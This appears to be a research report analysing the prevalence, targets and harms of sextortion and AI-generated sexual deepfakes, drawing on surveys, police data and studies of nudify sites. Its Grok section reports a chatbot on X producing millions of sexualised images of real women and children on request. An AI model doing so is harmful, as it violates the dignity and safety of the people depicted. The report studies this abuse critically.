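Both calculations miss deaths that nobody has linked to sextortion. But for the figure of one in 1,000 to be right, there would have to be about 710 suicides among the 710,000 victims of financial sextortion, almost twenty times the known number. Among the 3.2 million victims of all kinds, there would have to be about 3,200, or roughly a third of all suicides among Americans aged 14 to 18 over the same five years.

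Defend Young Minds also claims that sextortion is more than nine times as deadly as car crashes, which kill 11 in every 100,000 teenagers a year. But it compares sextortion deaths per reported victim with crash deaths per teenager. The 46 sextortion deaths it counts over about four years amount to roughly 0.05 per 100,000 teenagers a year, about 1/200 of the rate for crashes.

The exaggeration could itself do harm. Guidelines on reporting suicide advise against presenting it as a common or expected response to a problem, and a frightened boy who searches for "sextortion" may come across the figure when he is most vulnerable. More than 99.9% of victims survive, even by the calculation based on reports.

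## Have generative tools increased the number of victims?

Generative tools have probably added victims, but no survey has measured how many. In recent surveys, about 2% to 6% of teenagers said someone had used AI to make or share a sexual image of them. But the only national survey that asked the same questions before and after the tools spread found no rise in non-consensual sharing. The much larger numbers in the news are counts of images, website visits or reports, which cannot be converted into a number of victims.

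### What it takes to make a fake

The first sexual deepfakes put a real person's face on a performer's body, and the software took considerable skill to use. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes how the tools then became easier to use. Image generators that anyone could download and adapt arrived in the early 2020s, and a user could train one to reproduce a particular person from about 20 photographs. With the commercial nudify tools that followed, the user only has to upload one picture and click.

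Nudification services require little of their users. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) examined 20 of them in mid-2024 for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, and 18 automatically undressed the person in a photograph. Four never required an account, and six never asked the user's age. Only seven had a rule, stated in their terms of service, that the person in the picture must be an adult.

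Two years later, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 such websites. Most offer a few free images and then charge, sometimes as little as $1 each. Of the 163 sites that opened from the United Kingdom, two checked that users were adults, 61 only asked users to click "yes" to confirm it, and 100 had no age check. A child can therefore use many of these sites without money, technical skill or proof of age.

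Some people still want more control than a website offers, and they learn from other users on forums. Kevin Butler, a computer scientist who worked on the 2024 study, and his colleagues analysed about 360,000 posts on two forums from June to November 2025. According to the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images*, they found that some experienced users acted as teachers, and that more than half of these had helped newcomers become more advanced.

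Distribution has become easier too. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe four steps that an abuser once had to take: find a tool, obtain a picture, make the fake in private and post it. When a chatbot works inside a social network, an abuser can do all four with one public reply to a woman's photograph.

### How large is the market for nudify tools?

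Three counts of traffic to these sites measure different things, although together they look like a trend. The first comes from Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites it as evidence of growth. Another comes from press accounts of *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, an audit by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

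| Count | Sites | Visitors a month |
|---|---|---|
| Graphika, 2023 | 34 | over 24 million |
| Indicator, 2025 | 85 | about 18.5 million |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | about 40 million |

The differences between these estimates, a fall of a quarter and then a more than twofold rise, more likely reflect which sites each team counted than real changes in the audience. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue included face-swapping sites and general image editors that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors must have had other purposes. The choice of sites matters even among the biggest. The institute's top ten received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* puts the traffic of ten leading sites at just over 10 million visits in October 2025.

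The same Indicator article contains the only comparison over time. Visits to those ten sites rose 4% in six months, which suggests that traffic had levelled off. But people can now make fakes with phone apps, chat services and general chatbots, which website figures leave out.

Traffic is also a poor guide to the number of victims. Someone who visits three sites is counted three times, many visitors probably leave without uploading anything, and one who does upload pictures may target one person or fifty. The figures do show that demand is large and that a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate can easily get one.

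### The Grok episode

The largest known burst of sexual deepfakes came from Grok, a mainstream chatbot made by xAI that answers users publicly on the social network X. After Grok gained the ability to edit pictures in December 2025, people began replying to women's photographs by asking it to undress them. Cui and colleagues report that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

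The company limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing edits on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for requests that Grok change a woman's clothes or appearance, and found more than 428,000 between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most were made in roughly the two weeks up to 11 January. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

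The three million images depict fewer than three million victims. The institute found threads in which users made a series of increasingly vulgar requests about the same picture, so many women must appear in several images. "Sexualised" also covers more than nudity. Among the abusive conversations that Fontana and colleagues later studied, 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, while others put the person in a revealing outfit or changed the pose. If the January images were a similar mix, fewer than half were attempts at nudity.

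The restrictions did not end the abuse. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, and examined the roughly 50,000 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised pictures of real people, and human checks cut the total to about 1,500, or 3%. The rate did not fall over the five weeks. The true total for those weeks is far higher than 1,500, because the researchers sampled a limited number of conversations each day. The institute concluded that Grok appeared to have stopped producing such pictures, but it based this on reading a selection of posts. Fontana and colleagues have better evidence because they compared the pictures users submitted with those Grok produced.

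The episode is the closest thing to an experiment on how access affects abuse. Abuse rose steeply when users could make and publish a fake with one tap, and requests fell by about 90% once the company restricted the feature. Publicity explains some of the surge, since requests peaked when news coverage did and people may have joined in because of it. Some users may also have moved to other tools after the restriction. Even so, it is hard to believe that everyone who made a request in early January would otherwise have gone to a nudify site, made a picture and posted it under the woman's own photograph.

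### What do report counts show?

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, but this total is almost useless for counting victims. More than 1.1 million of the reports came from Amazon's AI division, which found suspected child sexual abuse material when it scanned data it uses to train AI models. Such material may include photographs of abuse posted years ago rather than images made with AI. NCMEC states that the Amazon reports contained no information that could help find an offender or a victim.

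About 182,000 reports, or 12%, involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. This is the best figure to quote, although it still includes both people who made an image and people whose request a company blocked. NCMEC does not describe the remaining 200,000 or so reports.

The count of known victims is much smaller. Since it began tracking the problem in 2023, NCMEC has classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and more than 275 children in such material have been identified. The true number of victims is certainly higher, because identifying a child takes police work and many images never reach NCMEC. Some of the material consists of AI-altered pictures of children whom offenders had already abused in person. Those children suffer a further wrong, but they were already victims before the tools existed.

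Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Production has probably grown, since NCMEC's figures and the Grok episode also suggest an increase. But the IWF's total depends partly on where its analysts search, and more images need not mean more victims, because one offender with a fast computer can make thousands of images of a single child.

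Reports from young people are closer to a count of victims. In the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, hundreds of British under-18s who had reported sexual images of themselves said the images were fake or manipulated. These children knew about the images and asked for help, which few do. UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation*, released in September 2026, states that less than 1% of children's experiences of online sexual exploitation and abuse reached the authorities.

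### How many people say it has happened to them?

Surveys ask people directly, and their answers differ by a factor of three or more.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, 2023 | adults in ten countries | being the victim of a sexual deepfake | ever | 2.2% |
| Thorn | Americans aged 13 to 20 | someone made a fake nude of them | ever | 6% |
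| UNICEF | internet users aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries | someone turned their picture into a sexual deepfake | past year | about 4% in some countries |
| Cubitt and colleagues, 2026 | Australians aged 16 to 18 | sharing of sexual images that involved AI | before 18 | 1.7% |

The ten-country survey gives an early baseline for adults, from when tools that make a sexual deepfake from one photograph were just becoming common. Its 2.2% victimization rate is low enough that careless answers could account for much of it. Later surveys have mostly questioned teenagers, so the trend among adults is unknown.

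In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 6% of 1,200 respondents said they had been victims of deepfake nudes, and the rate was the same among those aged 13 to 17. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 7.5%. The survey also found 24 people who admitted making fake nudes of others. About a quarter of them had never shown the pictures to anyone, so some victims will never know. The estimate is therefore too low to the extent that it misses these victims and too high to the extent that respondents answered carelessly, and nobody can tell which effect is larger.

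Thorn's surveys do not reveal a trend because they used different questions and covered different age groups. In 2023, 11% of children aged 9 to 17 thought that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. In the later survey, 12% of those aged 13 to 20 personally knew someone who had made or passed on such images.

UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) gives the largest estimate. The statement, on research with INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network against child sexual exploitation, reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries "disclosed" that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. That figure is extrapolated from a far smaller number of children who told an interviewer. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children at home in each country and multiplied the national rates by the number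 of children online. Even at a rate of 4% in every country, only about 440 of the 11,000 children surveyed would have reported this.

The samples are nationally representative, but the total is less exact than it looks. In a sample of 1,000 children, a rate of 4% has a margin of error of at least 1.2 percentage points either way. In a country with 10 million internet users of that age, the estimate could range from 280,000 to 520,000 victims. "At least" is justified only in that the total leaves out children who don't know about a fake or won't mention it.

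A higher figure comes from a Save the Children survey in Spain, cited in an Indicator article that beSpacific reposted in part. One in five young people said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude before they turned 18, more than three times Thorn's rate. Without the survey's question wording and recruitment method, this gap is weak evidence that the rates in Spain and the United States really differ.

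### The Australian survey of 2026

The most useful study for judging change is *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026). In March and April 2026, the researchers asked 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 the 2021 Australian Child Maltreatment Study's questions on non-consensual sharing and on sexual requests from adults. They asked those who said yes whether any of the incidents had involved AI.

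| | 2021 | 2026 | 2026 victims who said AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual sharing | 7.6% | 6.4% | 26.0% |
| Sexual requests from an adult | 17.7% | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| Either | 21.3% | 14.9% | 14.9% |

The two 14.9% figures in the bottom row match by coincidence. One is the share of all respondents who were victims, and the other is the share of those victims who said AI played a part.

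The 26.0% figure is imprecise because only about 120 respondents had experienced non-consensual sharing. About 30 of them mentioned AI, and the confidence interval runs from 17% to 35%. Multiplying 26.0% by the 6.4% of adolescents who had experienced such sharing gives 1.7% of all adolescents, with a plausible range of about 1.1% to 2.3%. Cubitt and colleagues also report that one in 25 had an experience involving AI, but that figure includes the experiences of respondents' friends.

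In the questionnaire, "involving AI" could mean generating or altering images, changing a voice or using a chatbot, so it covers more than sexual deepfakes. For the sharing of images, it most likely means that the picture was fake or altered. For requests from adults, it could mean that the adult used a chatbot to write the messages.

Other features make the estimate too low. Cubitt and colleagues counted everyone who answered "I don't know" about AI as a case in which AI was not used. They also kept the 2021 wording, which asks about sexual images "of you". A girl whose face someone has put on another body might say no because she doesn't think the image is of her. The question also covers only sharing, so it leaves out fakes that the maker kept or threatened to release but didn't. These differences probably explain part of the gap between 1.7% in Australia and Thorn's 6%.

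### Did online abuse fall after 2021?

Total victimisation was 6.4 percentage points lower in 2026 than in 2021, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Cubitt and colleagues nevertheless describe their estimates as in line with those of 2021, given sampling differences. That description is reasonable for non-consensual sharing, but less so for the total.

Differences in age explain much of the gap in sharing. Nine in ten of the 16- to 24-year-olds questioned in 2021 had turned 18, whereas most of the 2026 respondents were 16 or 17 and could still become victims before turning 18. Half of the 2021 victims were 15 or older when it first happened. If those first incidents were spread evenly over the ages of 15, 16 and 17, a survey of 16- to 18-year-olds would have missed about 11% of cases. That would lower the 2021 figure from 7.6% to about 6.9%, well inside the 2026 confidence interval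 of 5.4% to 7.6%.

The same correction would reduce the 2021 rate of sexual requests from adults only to about 16%, still well above 11.3%. Such requests may have become rarer, or the gap may come from differences between the two samples. The 2021 team dialled random numbers, while the 2026 team used an online panel with quotas for age, sex and region. It sent out 39,196 invitations, and fewer than 5% of the people invited ended up in the sample. Young people who join survey panels may have safer or riskier lives online than others. The privacy of an online survey should have raised the 2026 rate, since people usually admit more on a screen than to an interviewer.

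The comparison makes a large rise in non-consensual sharing unlikely, because sampling differences would have had to offset it almost exactly, but it does not prove that abuse fell.

### New victims, or old abuse by new means?

A stable total is compatible with very different effects of AI. If none of the 1.7% would otherwise have been victims, sharing without AI would have fallen to about 4.7%, and AI would have raised the number of victims by roughly a third. If the same classmates and former partners would instead have shared real pictures of all the same people, AI added no victims and only made the abuse easier, because perpetrators no longer had to obtain real pictures.

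The survey cannot separate these possibilities, partly because of how it asked about AI. Most victims of non-consensual sharing reported more than one incident, and the follow-up question was whether any incident had involved AI. Someone whose former boyfriend spread a real photograph, and whom a classmate later targeted with a fake, is counted in the 26% but would have been a victim without AI. Cubitt and colleagues also cite research from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published in 2022, which linked digitally altered sexual images to suffering several kinds of abuse. If that pattern holds for AI, the tools are often used against people who were already targets.

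In Thorn's survey of sextortion, threats to pass off someone else's picture as the victim's were more common than sexual deepfakes. A blackmailer with no real image of the victim could therefore already threaten them without a deepfake, though a convincing fake is presumably more frightening.

The better argument that generative tools have created new victims is that an abuser no longer needs a real sexual image of the person. Only 18% of the young people in Thorn's deepfake survey had sent anyone a sexual image of themselves before they were 18. Abusers can get images of some of the others through secret filming or coercion, but they can use a nudify tool on anyone with a photograph online. Many of the women whose pictures strangers altered with Grok had probably never had a sexual image in circulation, and the strangers had no other easy way to make one.

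Generative tools have therefore very likely increased the number of victims, though the Australian data suggest that the increase was modest up to early 2026. That conclusion may already be out of date. The survey asked about the whole of childhood, and its 18-year-old respondents had turned 15 in 2022 or 2023, before nudify tools were widespread. Victims were typically 14 when someone first shared an image of them. Many of the incidents in the 2026 data therefore happened when fakes were still difficult to make, and the share involving AI is probably higher among recent incidents. Asking victims of fakes whether anyone had ever shared a real image of them would show how many first became victims through AI.

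## Have generative tools changed who is targeted?

The clearest change is that generative tools have put at risk people who never took or sent a sexual image. Most sexual deepfakes that researchers find online show women, many of them famous. In South Korean police cases, most victims are teenagers or in their twenties, and most suspects are teenagers. Boys are also victims, perhaps about as often as girls, but the evidence for that comparison comes from a few dozen survey answers.

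### People who never shared an image

In Thorn's deepfake survey, only 13% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had ever shared a sexual image of themselves. The other 87% could not be victims of the most familiar form of abuse, in which someone passes on a picture they received in confidence, but nudify tools let people make sexual images of them anyway.

Since 2025, British under-18s who use the Report Remove service have been able to say that they believe an image of them is fake. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 397 reports included such an image in 2025, and 420 did in the first half of 2026. Analysts judged that the imagery in 268 of those 420 reports met the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material. The counts rely on what the children believed, and "fake" covers any kind of editing, so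 some of these children may also have had real images in circulation. The option was new in 2025, so part of the rise may reflect more children using it.

### Extortion with generated images

In Thorn's sextortion survey, 13% of the 285 victims (about 37 people) said the offender had used a sexual deepfake. Sampling error alone means the true share could be from 9% to 17%. Some of these victims may also have sent a real picture, so the figure does not measure how many people offenders could blackmail only because of AI.

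The 37 make up about 3% of everyone in that survey, whereas 6% of respondents in Thorn's deepfake survey said someone had made a fake nude of them. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests blackmail accounts for a large part of the deepfake cases victims know about. That would make sense, because a blackmailer has to tell the victim that the image exists, while someone who makes a fake out of curiosity does not.

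The Internet Watch Foundation has said that reports of fakes seem closely linked to financial sextortion, according to RTÉ's *Sextortion scams increase with rise of AI 'nudify' apps*. The foundation also found a guide by an offender who recommended nudify tools for blackmailing children and claimed to have used them against 13-year-old girls. The claim is unconfirmed, but it suggests that the method also appeals to offenders outside the gangs that demand money from boys. Mike Bowling, who commands the Kentucky State Police's electronic crime branch, told WKYU (2025) that his force was seeing more AI-generated exploitation, though he gave no figures.

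The best-known case is that of Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old from Kentucky who died by suicide in February 2025. After his death, his parents found messages on his phone demanding $3,000 and threatening to send an AI-generated nude picture of him to his friends and family, according to CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes*. His father said the offender had also threatened to harm the family, Forrester (2025) reports in *Death of Kentucky teen sparks investigation into possible sextortion scheme*. His mother said he had sent part of the money and the offender had replied that it was not enough.

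The claim that AI produced the picture comes from the teenager's parents. The Manchester Enterprise's *Officials investigating possible sextortion case after teen’s death* reports that the sheriff's office confirmed only that it was investigating the death, and that the FBI would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The parents' account deserves weight because they had seen the messages, though even a close relative may struggle to tell a good fake from a real photo. The threats very probably contributed to his death, but suicide rarely has a single cause. If the parents are right about the picture, the offender could blackmail him without first persuading him to send anything.

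### Women in public life

Deepfakes of famous people are easier to study than deepfakes of other people, because their makers share their work openly. One way to make them is to train a small add-on file, called an adapter, that lets an image generator reproduce one person's face and body. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a University of Oxford study (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), found 34,439 downloadable models tagged "Celebrity" on one sharing site. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times by the end of 2024.

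Of the 100 most popular of these models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Forty-six of the 100 imitated film and television actresses, 25 musicians, 14 performers in adult films and 13 internet personalities. Hawkins and colleagues also sorted a separate set of 2,083 deepfake models from two sites by the subject's apparent gender, and 96% depicted women.

Targets no longer need to be famous. Uploaders had tagged more than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models with "Instagram", and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. But a study of models tagged "Celebrity" will mostly find celebrities, so it provides little evidence about fakes of classmates or colleagues.

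Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used three AI language models to identify the people whom adapters on the same site imitated, and kept 8,243 individuals on whom the models agreed. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among women and public figures among men. Most of the people had ties to rich countries, mainly the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Language models can recognise only people with a public record, so this method also leaves out private individuals.

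Not all of these models are used to make sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but they had a reason to avoid such words because the site banned explicit pictures of real people. The evidence is clearer for deepfake videos. Wagner and Cetinic cite a 2023 report which found that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99% of the people in them were women. The sharing site has since banned models of real people, though about 5,000 of them reappeared on another platform.

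### Classmates, teachers and acquaintances

Police files show a different group of victims because they contain reported cases. *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that Japanese police handled 123 cases of sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, up from 60 a year earlier. Seventy-nine of the victims were in junior high school, 38 in high school and three in elementary school. In 83 cases, about two-thirds, the suspect attended the same school as the victim. Only seven cases involved someone the victim had met online.

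South Korean police data also cover adults. The Star's *Police* (2024) reports that 59.8% of 527 victims between 2021 and 2023 were teenagers and 32.1% were in their twenties. The share of young victims was lower at a state support centre, where 36.9% of the 781 people who sought help over deepfakes in roughly the first eight months of 2024 were minors, according to The Korea Times (2024). Part of the gap arises because "teenagers" includes people aged 18 and 19. The centre also mostly helps people get content removed, as Jung (2026) notes in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*, which may attract adults whose images are on foreign sites. A pupil who knows which classmate made a fake has more reason to go to the police.

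Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. A single fake can become known to hundreds of pupils, so this figure reflects how far the problem has spread among schools rather than the number of victims. Pupils also target staff. RTÉ reports that Spanish prosecutors investigated three pupils over AI-generated pornographic images of classmates and teachers.

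Evidence about adults who target people they know comes mainly from criminal cases. In August 2024, South Korean investigators uncovered Telegram chat rooms whose members exchanged sexual deepfakes of people they knew, according to The Korea Herald. In September 2026, South Korean police arrested an officer from a Seoul police station, accused of making more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew over more than two years. According to Jung (2026), *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, investigators also found about 1,300 illegally filmed videos and 1,600 items of child sexual abuse material in his possession. If the accusations are true, he used AI alongside other forms of image-based abuse. The police figures don't show how often a partner, a former partner or a colleague makes the fake.

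### Do AI cases hit boys harder?

Cubitt and colleagues concluded from their 2026 survey of Australians aged 16 to 18 that AI-facilitated abuse "disproportionately targeted boys". Among victims of non-consensual sharing, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls said AI was involved. But girls were more likely than boys to be victims, so these percentages have to be multiplied by each sex's overall rate to compare their risk of AI-facilitated abuse.

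| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Victims of non-consensual sharing | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Share of those victims who said AI was involved | 19.7% | 37.5% |
| All respondents with a case involving AI | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| All respondents with only cases without AI | 6.0% | 3.1% |

The risk of a case involving AI was therefore about the same for both sexes. The rates of 1.9% for boys and 1.5% for girls represent roughly 18 boys and 13 girls, so chance could easily account for the difference, and girls could face the higher risk. AI is involved in a larger share of boys' cases mainly because boys suffer about half as much of the abuse that doesn't involve AI.

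Answers of "I don't know" counted as cases without AI, so girls' share would be too low if girls were less sure than boys how an image had been made. Among victims who had received sexual requests from adults, boys also mentioned AI more often than girls (19.8% against 3.2%). That works out to about 1.5% of all boys and 0.5% of all girls, a clearer difference. But it is based on about 15 boys and four girls, whose cases may not have involved a fake picture.

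Thorn's deepfake survey also found many male victims. About 10% of younger teenage boys said someone had made a fake nude of them, the same rate as among young adult women and higher than the 6% for the whole sample. The survey had only 82 victims, and a few boys answering as a joke could account for much of the 10%. Still, two surveys in different countries suggest boys are a substantial share of victims.

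This is compatible with the finding that almost all sexual deepfakes online show women, because the studies of websites count videos or models and the surveys count people. Suppose that users post 1,000 fakes of one actress, while blackmailers make one fake of each of ten boys, send it to him and never publish it. More than 99% of all the images would show a woman, but ten of the 11 victims would be boys. Financial sextortion, which mostly hits boys, produces this kind of private image, while public sites serve an audience that mainly wants pictures of women.

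Other evidence still suggests that, among minors, girls are targeted more often than boys. The Internet Watch Foundation found that girls appeared most often in the AI-generated child sexual abuse images it identified in the first half of 2026. Offenders had circulated those images, too.

### Who makes them, and why?

Little is known about motives, because few people admit to making sexual deepfakes. The 24 people who admitted it in Thorn's deepfake survey gave reasons such as sexual curiosity, pleasure, pressure from friends and revenge, and one 14-year-old boy said he had wanted to get back at people who bullied him. About three-quarters had made fakes of girls or women. Most (62%) said they had depicted an adult, and about a third had depicted a minor. Three in ten had shared the images with pupils at their school. Each respondent accounts for about four percentage points, so these percentages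 are only a rough guide.

In *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a report for a public foundation in South Korea's Gyeonggi Province, 백 and 박 (2025) link offenders' motives to a spreading youth culture that treats breaking moral rules as a thrill. This would explain why some offenders share fakes of people they know with strangers, although this motive is hard to tell apart from ordinary bullying or sexual interest.

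Money motivates some offenders much more than others. Blackmailers want payment, and RTÉ cites an estimate that 85 nudify sites may together earn up to $36 million a year. But the people who uploaded the 34,439 "Celebrity" models received only about $1,500 in tips, or four cents a model. Half of the 2,804 uploaders shared just one model, while one user uploaded 975.

Most suspects in South Korean deepfake cases are teenagers. Between January and November 2024, teenagers made up 80.8% of 573 suspects, and 94 suspects were aged 10 to 13, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. Over the following year the share of teenagers was 61.8%, or 895 people, The Korea Herald reports. Teenagers made up a much smaller share of suspects in other online sex crimes, about 38%. This figure comes from subtracting the deepfake cases from the totals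 in Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025), which reports 3,557 arrests for all online sex crimes, 47.6% of them of teenagers, and 1,438 for deepfakes.

Police attribute the high number of young suspects to young people's digital skills and to editing tools that are easy to use. Teenagers are probably also easier to catch, because a pupil who shares a deepfake with classmates leaves many witnesses. An adult who posts under a false name may continue for years, as the Seoul officer allegedly did. The real share of teenagers among offenders is therefore probably lower than these figures suggest.

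### Groups with little data

Recent surveys have mostly questioned people aged 12 to 20, so nobody knows how often abusers use nudify tools against women in their thirties or against older people. The surveys also leave out children under 12, although the Japanese cases include three children in elementary school.

The Australian survey included only about 34 young people who are neither boys nor girls, too few to analyse, and Cubitt and colleagues gave no separate figures for them. In the 2021 Australian study, this group reported non-consensual sharing more often than girls or boys did. Thorn found that 18% of LGBTQ+ teenagers knew someone who had been the target of a fake nude, compared with 13% of all respondents, but the LGBTQ+ group was also small.

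## Does a fake image harm its victim as much as a real one?

Nobody knows, because no published study appears to have given the same mental-health questionnaire to victims of real and fake images. Most of the ways a sexual image hurts the person in it do not require the image to be real, so a convincing fake that spreads round a school probably does about as much harm as a real picture. A fake that viewers recognise as fake, or that only its maker sees, probably does less harm on average. The evidence for both conclusions comes mainly from interviews and individual cases.

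### How a sexual image harms the person in it

The most useful evidence comes from two sets of interviews. *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews in 2017 and 2018 with 75 victims of all kinds of image-based sexual abuse, 25 each in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews in June 2024 with 15 victims and ten perpetrators of sexual deepfakes in Australia. An image can harm someone by violating their consent, exposing them to others, spreading beyond their control, changing what people believe about them, attracting harassment, and leaving them afraid of what will happen next.

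McGlynn and colleagues separate the wrong of making or sharing a sexual image without consent from the harm that follows. A fake violates consent as completely as a secretly taken photograph does, but it may involve less betrayal. In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, nearly half of the perpetrators were current or former partners, and victims who described harms in their own words most often mentioned a loss of trust in other people. A stranger who alters a public photograph does not betray a relationship with the victim, but a friend or former partner who does so betrays one.

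Exposure is the harm that depends most on the image being real. A real picture shows the victim's actual body and may reveal a relationship or a sexual orientation that the victim kept private. A fake reveals nothing true, but it can start or feed a rumour. One man Flynn and colleagues interviewed had made fake sexual images of a male friend, partly because others were teasing the friend for seeming gay. Part of the pain of exposure comes from what family members think. A woman in McGlynn's interviews said the worst thing was the shame of disappointing her parents, and parents who believe a fake is real could be disappointed too.

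Copies of a fake spread just as copies of a real picture do. One woman told McGlynn and colleagues that there would never be a day in her life when all the images of her could be deleted. Deleting a deepfake protects the victim even less, because anyone who still has the original photograph can make another fake.

People don't need a real picture to start harassing someone. *Tarran's classmates were AirDropping a photo on the school bus* (Ciccarelli, 2026) gives the account of Tarran Frost, who went to school in Victoria, Australia. When she was 16, someone edited her bikini selfie into a fake nude with an ordinary photo-editing tool, not generative AI. She thought the result was so bad that nobody would believe it, but some classmates treated it as real. Sexual rumours and prank calls continued until she left school. She developed stress eczema and saw a psychologist for her whole final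 year. The picture did not cause all of the bullying, because the prank calls had begun before it, but she describes it as the start of the worst period.

Victims can also live in fear when the image is fake, and sometimes when no image has spread. Each time an email or message arrived, one of McGlynn's interviewees wondered whether somebody was telling her that her pictures were finally out. Others kept checking pornography sites. In Flynn's study, eight of the 15 victims had faced a threat to create a deepfake. One woman's friend told her that he would make naked pictures of her, send them to others and say that they came from her, and that "no one would know".

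McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 victims and found that the form of the abuse did not determine how much harm they suffered. This is weak support for the claim that fakes are as harmful as real pictures, because very few of the victims had been targeted with digitally altered images of themselves, and the interviews predate nudify tools. Most had answered adverts or appeals, so they had probably suffered more than other victims, and 89% were women.

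### Does it help that the victim can deny a fake?

People who think fakes do less harm point out that the victim can truthfully say the picture is not real. A 16-year-old girl in Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) said that the panic and fear go away once everyone knows it is a deepfake. According to Flynn and colleagues, the claim that fakes do less harm was also used to justify leaving deepfakes out of the law on image-based abuse in England and Wales before legislation in 2023.

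Denial helps only if the victim finds out about the picture, reaches the people who have seen it and convinces them. Flynn's interviews show how each step can fail. One woman learned of a fake when someone she could not identify emailed her a link to a website where it was already public. Another was at work when people began messaging her about an account in her name. It mixed real photographs of her with pictures of her face on another woman's naked body, alongside a claim that she was selling sexual content. The real photographs would have made the fake ones easier to believe.

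Some young people in Thorn's survey also thought it mattered whether viewers believed the image was real. Of those who considered deepfake nudes harmful, 25% gave as a reason that viewers cannot tell they are fake. Of those who thought they were harmless or that it depended on the situation, 40% said they would be more likely to see harm if viewers believed the image was real.

Some of the harm remains even when people believe the victim's denial. Frost said that the principle of it hurt her more than the picture did. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a 2025 paper on how such images affect children and adults, describes humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control among victims even when the material is entirely synthetic. Someone who knows that classmates have looked at a sexual picture with her face on it may feel degraded even if none of them thought it was real.

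As fakes become common, victims of real images might also find it more useful to deny them. A woman whose former boyfriend posts a genuine picture can say that he made it with AI, and people may believe her. That would make real images less harmful and bring their harm closer to that of fakes. No study has tested whether victims do this or whether it works.

A blackmailer may use a fake image even though it should give him less power over the victim than a real one would. One man in Flynn's study kept his clothes on during a video call with a stranger, who then made a fake nude from his social media pictures and demanded money. When he refused to pay, the stranger sent the image to at least one of the man's friends.

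### Reasons a fake might do more harm

A fake can show anything its maker wants, including acts the victim has never performed. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 survey of Americans in which opposition to AI-made intimate images was strongest when they showed sexual acts. AI tools can also turn old footage of child sexual abuse into new and more violent images of the same victims. The 2025 paper on child sexual abuse material suggests that this could distort survivors' memories of the abuse and deepen their sense of helplessness. This prediction is plausible, but the paper also states that it is not yet clear whether AI material produces distinct patterns of trauma.

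A deepfake victim also cannot prevent a repeat by being more careful, which could add to the fear. In focus groups run by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, teenagers aged 15 to 17, especially girls, generally thought that deepfake abuse could be more harmful than non-consensual sharing of real images. But they were imagining how victims feel, and any worry about becoming victims themselves may have led them to rate the danger highly.

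Victims may also get less help if other people dismiss a fake as unreal. Three victims in Flynn's study tried to report to the police, who took no action. Officers advised one to change her phone number and told another to delete the photo. Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka interviewed 12 survivors, lawyers, activists, technologists and researchers in Mexico, and count failures by institutions, unstable evidence and exhaustion among the harms of deepfake abuse. But police also turn away victims of real images, and neither study compared how police treat the two groups.

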